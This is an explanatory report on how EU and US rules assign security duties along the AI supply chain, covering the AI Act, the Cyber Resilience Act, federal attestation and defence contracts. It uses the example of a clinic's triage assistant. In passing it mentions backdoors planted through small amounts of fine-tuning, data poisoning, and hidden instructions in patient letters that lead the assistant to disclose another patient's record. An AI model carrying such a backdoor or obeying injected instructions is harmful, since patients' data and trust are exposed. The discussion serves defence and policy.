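The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists three ways in which another firm can become the provider:

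1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
2. It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The clinic's vendor is a provider because it built the assistant and sells it under its own name. The clinic could also become a provider without intending to. If it had bought the administrative version, which sorts appointment requests and billing questions, and began using it to triage emergency patients, it would have given the program a high-risk purpose and would take on duties meant for a firm that develops AI systems.

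The original provider must then help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where these are relevant. But the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a vendor that never offered its program for emergencies, but any vendor could routinely add such a statement to its manual. A clinic that overlooked the statement would have the provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

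Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, service or component for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that this is meant to let providers who rely on other firms' inputs comply fully with the Act. The triage assistant's vendor could therefore ask the base developer how it checked its training data and which failures it knows about.

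The article gives the vendor a legal basis for asking but doesn't list what the vendor must receive. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but using them would be voluntary. CERRE also warns that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, a firm that collected data for the base developer supplies nothing directly to the vendor and may not be covered by any agreement with the vendor.

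The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification.

### Modifiers and resellers under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under a similar rule in the CRA, a firm that substantially modifies someone else's product with digital elements and supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer. Its duties cover the part it changed, or the whole product if the change affects the product's overall security.

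The UK code leaves out firms that only sell AI, but the CRA gives distributors some duties. They must check that a product has a CE mark, stop supplying it if they have reason to believe it doesn't comply, and tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of.

Firms must also be able to tell the authorities who supplied a product to them and, where they have the information, whom they supplied. They must keep these records for ten years. An authority can therefore trace a product through more of the supply chain than any one firm could, but the clinic has no right to the same information.

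### Fine-tuning and the one-third guideline

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A firm that fine-tunes such a model might reasonably wonder whether it has these duties too.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission assumes the change is that significant if the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

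Suppose that the base developer used 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model, and the vendor used 10²⁰ to fine-tune it. The vendor's share is

10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.000033, or about 0.003%.

The threshold is a third of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 10²⁴, which is 10,000 times the vendor's 10²⁰. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. If the model has 70 billion weights, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train it on about 240 million tokens, or 600,000 letters of 400 tokens each. The vendor would reach the threshold only after training on six billion such letters.

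A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The vendor's fine-tuning would still be 0.3% of the lower threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. Above it, the modifier's duties generally cover only the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

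The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is easy to measure but a poor guide to security, since Souly and colleagues needed only a little fine-tuning to plant a backdoor. The threshold does less harm than this suggests, because it only decides who counts as the provider of the model, and the vendor is still the provider of the assistant however little fine-tuning it did.

The guidelines leave a gap in the documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies with the Act. If nobody updates the model's documentation, it may no longer describe how the model behaves. The triage assistant is a high-risk system, so the vendor's documentation for it should describe the changes. The administrative version is probably not high-risk, so its changes could go undocumented.

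### Open-weight models with no paid supplier

The vendor downloaded the base model for free and may never have spoken to its developer, but that doesn't remove the developer's duties under the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a developer keeps its duties for a model when others build it into systems for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded that market.

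A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, but it must still publish the summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access for any reason other than security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Publishing the weights isn't always enough to qualify, because some open-weight models have licences that restrict how people may use them.

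Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The base developer would therefore need an agreement with the vendor of a high-risk assistant, even though it may not know the vendor exists. It could perhaps publish standard terms alongside the licence, but these would contain only what it was willing to offer. If they were inadequate, the vendor might have to choose another model.

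The CRA exempts more developers. Free and open-source software falls outside the manufacturer's duties if its maker doesn't monetise it, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act. A hub doesn't become a distributor just by hosting files on an open repository.

"Open-source software stewards" have lighter duties. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and help keep it viable. They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they help develop the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development.

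It is unclear how these categories apply to open-weight models. The CRA defines open-source software by its source code, and a developer may publish weights without the code that produced them. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially, and the exemption for unpaid work would then not cover it.

### Objections to duties for upstream developers

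Developers who give software away have no sales revenue to pay for assessments and paperwork, and might stop publishing if the law required both. The European Parliament and Council wrote the exemptions in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) partly to encourage open-source development, though the Act's recitals contain no estimate of how many projects the full requirements would discourage.

The objection to an exemption is that it doesn't remove the fault, which passes to everyone who uses the component. The CRA therefore puts more of the work on the firms that profit. Manufacturers must do due diligence on the free components they use, and if they develop a fix for one, they must share the fix with its maintainer. The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source software, which firms that use it could pay for.

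A developer can also object that it doesn't know what others will do with its model. Cobbe and colleagues agree that developers often lack this knowledge. That is a good reason not to require a base developer to assess the risks in every clinic that uses its model. But a developer can publish hashes, record data sources and disclose known failures without knowing who its users are, so the objection is weaker against requiring those steps.

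Paperwork costs small firms more in proportion to their sales. The CRA provides a simplified documentation form for them, and the bodies that assess products must consider their interests when setting fees, but small firms must meet the same security requirements as large ones. They may benefit from duties on their suppliers, because a firm like the clinic's vendor could hardly persuade a large AI company to share test results unless the law required it.

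### Models reached through an interface

Many vendors' programs send each message to an AI company's servers and get an answer back, so the vendors never receive a model file. They can't compute a hash of the weights or scan them for backdoors, and the AI company can update the model while the vendors' own code stays the same. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers may lack the information or capacity to reassess a model after each update.

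A firm can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to what the user writes. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that several organisations in a supply chain may each add their own instructions, and that each can see only what it wrote. A vendor might test the service thoroughly and then get different answers because another firm has reworded its own instructions.

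Hosted models also have security advantages. No file passes from a hub to the vendor, so nobody can swap it on the way. The AI company can repair a fault for all its customers at once, although a bad update reaches them just as quickly. It also knows who those customers are, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may have no way to warn people who still use an old copy.

The vendor can detect some changes by sending the same 1,000 ordinary messages to the model every day. If an update changes the ranking of 1% of such messages, the chance that all 1,000 rankings stay the same is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The vendor must allow for some variation, because a model may not give the same answer every time. The test would still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

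EU law covers hosted models unevenly. The CRA doesn't extend to another company's general model service, but Article 25(4) of the AI Act fills part of the gap for high-risk systems. It requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers of components, services and models. The vendor could use that agreement to ask for a fixed version of the model, notice of changes, time to repeat its tests and a description of any standing instructions.

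### Who would answer to the clinic

If the triage assistant is used in the EU, the clinic should turn first to the vendor, whichever of the four faults occurred. Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor will have to answer to the authorities for the whole assistant, including the base model. The compensation it owes the clinic will depend largely on their contract, which should make the vendor responsible for every component it chose, including free ones.

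The vendor would have little excuse for the intruder on its build machine or the swapped model file. It would have a better defence for the backdoor if it had scanned the model and found nothing, so the contract should also specify whether the vendor pays when it was not careless. The clinic would probably find it hard to claim anything from the base developer, with which it has no contract. The clinic might share the blame for the malicious letter if it had ignored a warning or given the assistant access to more records than it needed.

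The clinic also has to answer to its patients. Cobbe and colleagues expect that customers of AI services will usually be "controllers" under EU data protection law, which makes them primarily responsible for how they use personal data. The clinic's contract with the vendor can't by itself settle who is a controller, because the EU's highest court looks at who actually influences the processing, and more than one firm can be a controller. A patient whose record the assistant disclosed could therefore complain to the clinic even if the vendor caused the fault.

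## How compliance is shown: attestation, audit and conformity assessment

A contract that makes the vendor answer for every component helps the clinic after something has gone wrong. Before signing it, the clinic also needs evidence that the vendor works as it claims to. The vendor can supply that evidence, the clinic can check the vendor's practices, or they can bring in an independent assessor. Under NIST's 2022 guidance for federal buyers, a supplier's own statement is generally enough unless the risk calls for a check by the buyer or an independent assessor, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

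The evidence a rule accepts need not match the rule's scope. In 2022 NIST proposed criteria for a consumer label on software. The label would go on a product, but NIST's 15 criteria include secure development processes and records of the software's integrity and provenance. A shopper who saw the label might assume that the program had withstood attempts to break into it, when much of the evidence concerned how its maker developed it.

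### The attestation form for federal suppliers

The largest experiment with suppliers' own statements took place in US federal purchasing. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-22-18, September 2022), a memorandum from Office of Management and Budget (OMB) director Shalanda Young, allowed agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested to following practices from NIST's guidance. Self-attestation was the minimum. Agencies could also require an independent assessment of critical software and ask for an SBOM, the results of automated code checks, or proof that the producer accepts reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders.

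Young's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), also known as M-23-16, extended the deadlines that June. Agencies had to collect attestations for critical software within three months after a common form was approved, and for all other software within six. A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could explain what it did instead and submit a plan for closing the gap. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension. If the agency found the explanation unsatisfactory, it had to stop using the software.

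CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, as CISA's page *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) records. The chief executive signs it, or an employee with authority to bind the company. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signer states that, to the best of their knowledge, the company consistently does four things:

- It develops and builds software in separate, protected and monitored environments, with multi-factor authentication.
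- It makes a good-faith effort to secure its own code and third-party components, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps provenance records for both "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and runs a programme for receiving reports of them.

The first item addresses fault 1, the intruder on the build machine, and is quite specific. The next two would matter for fault 2, the swapped model file, but the words "good-faith" and "feasible" give a company a lot of discretion. The form also covers only part of the SSDF. CISA's table of related SSDF tasks includes none from PW.1, the practice on designing software against likely attacks, so a company could sign truthfully without considering how someone might attack its product.

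Anyone who wilfully gives false information on the form may be committing a federal crime. The signed statement also applies to later versions of the software until the company reports that its practices have changed. The company doesn't have to attach any evidence to a signed form, though it can submit an independent assessment instead of signing.

Only the producer of the finished software attests, because Young considers that firm "best positioned to ensure its security". Agencies therefore need not collect statements from the makers of its components. If a federal hospital bought the triage assistant, only the vendor would sign, not the developer of the base model. If the hospital downloaded the open-weight model itself, nobody would sign, because the form excludes software that is free and publicly available. In M-23-16, Young explains that users of free programs such as web browsers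 cannot negotiate with the producer. The agency must still assess the risk of using such software.

The form was not designed with AI in mind. It mentions neither model weights nor training data, and CISA's table includes none of the six tasks that NIST added in its AI profile. A vendor that took "software" to mean code could sign the form after protecting its source code but leaving its fine-tuned weights on a shared drive.

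### The checks that Biden ordered and Trump cancelled

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the government to start checking these statements. His Executive Order 14144 appeared in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). Biden's stated reason was that some suppliers had committed to security practices and still not fixed well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities. He planned the following steps:

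1. New contract terms would require suppliers to send CISA attestations that a computer can read, "high-level artifacts" (records that support the attestations) and a list of the civilian agencies they sell to.
2. CISA would check that every attestation was complete, and continuously compare a sample of them with the supporting records.
3. If the records were insufficient, CISA would notify the supplier and the agency, and consider the supplier's response.
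4. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results with the names of suppliers and software versions, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

These checks could have caught a company that claimed to use multi-factor authentication but had no record of it. They would not have tested the software. Biden acknowledged the limits of evidence about process elsewhere in the order, writing that secure development practices are not sufficient against well-resourced and determined state attackers and that suppliers must also address how they deliver software and "the security of the software itself".

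President Trump's Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 kept that phrase but dropped the explanation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), deletes the whole plan for checking attestations. It keeps the instruction to revise the SSDF but omits two later steps in Biden's order, under which OMB would have added selected practices from the revised SSDF to its requirements and CISA would have updated the form to match. There is therefore no longer a set process for adding the revision to federal purchasing requirements.

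The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), objects to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security. It also argues that individual departments are better placed to make technical decisions because they can weigh them against their budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes a broader change. Earlier administrations tried to consolidate responsibility for cybersecurity at the federal level, whereas the order moves that responsibility to industry or removes it.

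The complaint about checklists fits the form better than the checks that Trump cancelled. Signing a list of practices may well become a formality, and comparing a sample of signatures with the underlying records is a way to prevent that. The complaint about burden is harder to judge. CISA estimated that the form takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, but that covers only the paperwork, not the cost of practices such as separating build environments. Suppliers would also have had to assemble the supporting records.

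### What federal agencies may still demand

The attestation requirement itself lasted until 23 January 2026, when OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded both of Young's memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). In this memorandum, M-26-05, he repeats the White House's objection almost word for word and adds that the old policy diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and neglected threats from insecure hardware.

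Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and write assurance policies that match their risks. How they do so is largely up to them. Vought lists several things they may use:

- the attestation form;
- contract terms that require a producer to provide a current SBOM on request, which for a cloud service should describe the environment that is actually running;
- the SSDF "and associated appendices";
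- CISA's guidance on bills of materials for software and hardware.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the practical effect of the rescission as a shift from uniform requirements to a decentralised approach. A supplier to several agencies may now face different questions from each, so the change won't necessarily reduce its paperwork. An agency with skilled staff can ask for better evidence than the old form provided, while one without them can ask for very little.

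M-26-05 doesn't mention AI, but an agency buying the triage assistant could still write AI into its own policy. For instance, it could ask the vendor to attest to PS.1.3, the task on protecting weights in NIST's AI profile (SP 800-218A), and to provide an AIBOM instead of an ordinary SBOM. The agency would have to think of these requests itself, because the profile is a separate publication that the memo doesn't name.

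Two other federal measures mention AI but don't supply this evidence. In Executive Order 14306, Trump told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing procedures for managing software flaws. Those procedures apply after someone finds a flaw. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before wider release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government selects these models by their cyber capabilities. Finding that a model could help someone attack a network would not show whether the model itself had a backdoor.

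### AI security in defence contracts

Congress has gone further for the Department of Defense. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security.

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses. The copy of the law in the policy database AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists threats the policy must address, including tampering with models, hidden instructions in prompts, supply-chain attacks and model files that run malicious code when opened. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department had to give Congress a review of its current practices by 31 August 2026.

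According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Department of Defense must write a security framework for AI and require its contractors to follow it, so the section affects suppliers directly. The framework covers weights, training data, source code and the software developers use to evaluate a model, and it must address data poisoning. The strictest requirements apply to systems that the most capable attackers would want, and should give them protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits of these requirements against how much they might slow AI development.

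This scope covers process, supply chain and product, but the evidence Congress chose mostly concerns the contractor. The department must, as far as possible, build the framework as an extension of existing schemes such as its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, contractors show that they protect sensitive government information on their own computers, either by assessing themselves or by hiring an outside assessor. An assessor trained for that work could check who has access to a file of weights, but would need quite different skills to check whether the weights contain a backdoor.

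Progress may be slow. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?* that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC, which the framework would extend, took years to complete. The Washington Examiner reports in *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* that on 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, due to begin on 10 November, and started a review of the scheme meant to reduce the burden on contractors.

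### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) specifies the properties a product must have and gives manufacturers three main ways to show that it has them. Two involve a notified body, an assessor that a national government has approved.

| Route | Who assesses | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control | The manufacturer | Its own product and its handling of vulnerabilities |
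| Type examination | A notified body | The product's design and documentation, samples of its critical parts, and the handling of vulnerabilities |
| Full quality assurance | A notified body | The manufacturer's system for designing, developing and testing products and handling their vulnerabilities |

For most products, the manufacturer can use internal control and sign the declaration on its own responsibility. This resembles the American form, but the manufacturer declares that the product meets the requirements, not merely that the firm follows certain practices. The administrative version of the assistant would probably qualify for internal control.

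The CRA sets stricter rules for products whose failure would endanger many others. It divides "important" products into two classes. The first includes password managers, operating systems and home virtual assistants, whose manufacturers may assess their own products only if they fully apply a recognised standard or an equivalent. Products in the second class, such as firewalls, always need outside assessment or certification. Products on a short "critical" list, such as smartcards, may eventually need a European security certificate. The lists do not depend on whether a product contains AI.

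Under Article 12(2) of the CRA, the manufacturer of a product that counts as a high-risk AI system generally follows the AI Act's procedure, which is also self-assessment for most of the uses in the AI Act's Annex III. The firm that sells the recruitment program can therefore declare by itself that the program resists poisoning and adversarial inputs. Article 12(3) makes an exception so that products aren't exempted from outside assessment because they contain AI. Suppose a network management program, an important product under the CRA, is also a high-risk AI system because it serves as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. Its manufacturer must use the CRA's stricter procedure for cybersecurity, even though the AI Act would allow self-assessment.

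When assessing the triage assistant under the medical device law, a notified body would probably also consider the AI Act's requirements. The clinic would then have an outside opinion on the assistant that it could not get for the administrative version.

### Why the missing standards matter

A harmonised standard gives technical detail to an EU law's general requirements. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Authorities can still challenge the product, but they must show what is wrong with it.

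Without such a standard, a firm that assesses itself has to define "appropriate" protection against data poisoning and then judge whether it has achieved it. A notified body is more independent but has no standard to apply either, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model. For the first class of important products, a manufacturer with no recognised standard to apply also has to pay for an outside assessment.

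The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, to support Article 15 of the AI Act. A draft can help a firm plan its tests, but it gives no presumption of conformity. ETSI's finished standard, EN 304 223, does not give one either.

### Approving a product by auditing its maker

Under full quality assurance, a manufacturer can use evidence about its process to show that it meets a rule about the product. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, visits its premises if it has any, and returns periodically. It also looks at the technical documentation for one product in each category, but it doesn't have to examine every product the manufacturer sells.

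Full quality assurance suits software that changes often. A type-examination certificate applies to the version examined, and the manufacturer has to go back to the notified body about changes that may affect compliance. A vendor that retrains its model every month might spend much of the year waiting for approval. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the procedure for testing and releasing each retrained model, and the vendor follows it. The auditors would probably also ask about the build machine, which the CRA's list of product requirements barely covers. But if the procedure has no test for hidden instructions in letters, each release can be vulnerable to them even when the vendor follows the procedure.

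Evaluators under the Common Criteria combine the two kinds of evidence. They test the product, look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and check how the developer controls versions of the product. At the higher of the seven standard assurance levels, they also examine how the developer delivers the product and protects its development site. A higher level means a more rigorous evaluation, not more security features. This approach is more thorough than either kind of evidence alone, but it is slow and expensive, which limits its use for a model that will soon be retrained.

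The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to go further towards assessing the developer. It began its Software Precertification Pilot in 2017 with nine companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA would appraise a company's culture and performance on five principles, including responsibility for cybersecurity. A company that did well would get a shorter review of its software, or no review before sale for some lower-risk products. The FDA would then monitor how the products performed in use.

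The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a programme would need a change in the law. Under its existing powers, it couldn't appraise the company instead of doing the normal review, or make participants hand over information that the law did not already require. The FDA never ran the full programme, so the pilot didn't establish whether well-run companies make software safe enough to need less checking, though the outcome is sometimes taken as proof that assessing developers doesn't work.

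### Do attested practices lead to fewer vulnerabilities?

There is little evidence on whether attestation works. Biden's order mentions suppliers that made commitments and left known flaws unfixed, but gives no figures. The White House and Vought call the old system unproven, which is fair, but neither offers evidence for the system that replaced it. OMB had planned to count extensions, waivers and products that fell short of the minimum practices, but those counts would have measured compliance rather than security. Biden's planned checks, whose results were to be published, would at least have shown how many attestations were accurate.

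The closest test, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023), compared automatically measured security practices in open-source packages with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in each package. The practices explained only 9–12% of the variation, and packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

Popular, well-maintained packages probably attract more people looking for vulnerabilities, and a project that welcomes reports will receive more of them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that good practices cause flaws. The result does show how hard the question is to answer with public data, since a low count can mean either that a program is secure or that nobody has examined it. The problem is worse for AI models, because a poisoned model may never lead to a report.

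### What the clinic could ask for

The clinic can't rely on any government to collect this evidence for it, but it can borrow the documents that governments have designed.

| Document | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation, based on CISA's form with the AI profile's tasks added | The vendor claims to protect its build machines, data and weights | Whether the claim is true |
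| Independent assessor's report on the same practices | Somebody outside the vendor has checked them | Whether this release is secure |
| EU declaration of conformity | The vendor accepts legal responsibility for the product's compliance | How well it tested, if it assessed itself |
| AIBOM and signed record of the fine-tuning run | The vendor started from the model the base developer published | Whether that model was poisoned |
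| Report of attack tests on the clinic's own version and settings | The assistant withstood the listed attacks | Attacks not on the list, and rare triggers |
| List of practices the vendor does not follow | Where the clinic needs its own safeguards | Gaps the vendor has not noticed |

A small clinic probably won't get all six items. The attack tests should come first, because an attacker can exploit fault 4 without access to anyone's computers, and the report shows the clinic whether hidden instructions reached another patient's record. The list of gaps is easy for the vendor to produce and hard to fake convincingly, since the clinic also learns something from a vendor that claims to have none. An independent assessment is most useful against fault 1, which the clinic can't check itself, but it is the most expensive item and a small vendor may not have one.

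Each document should identify the version it covers. A statement about working practices can reasonably still apply to the next version, but a test report can't, so the contract should specify who pays for new attack tests when the vendor retrains the assistant.
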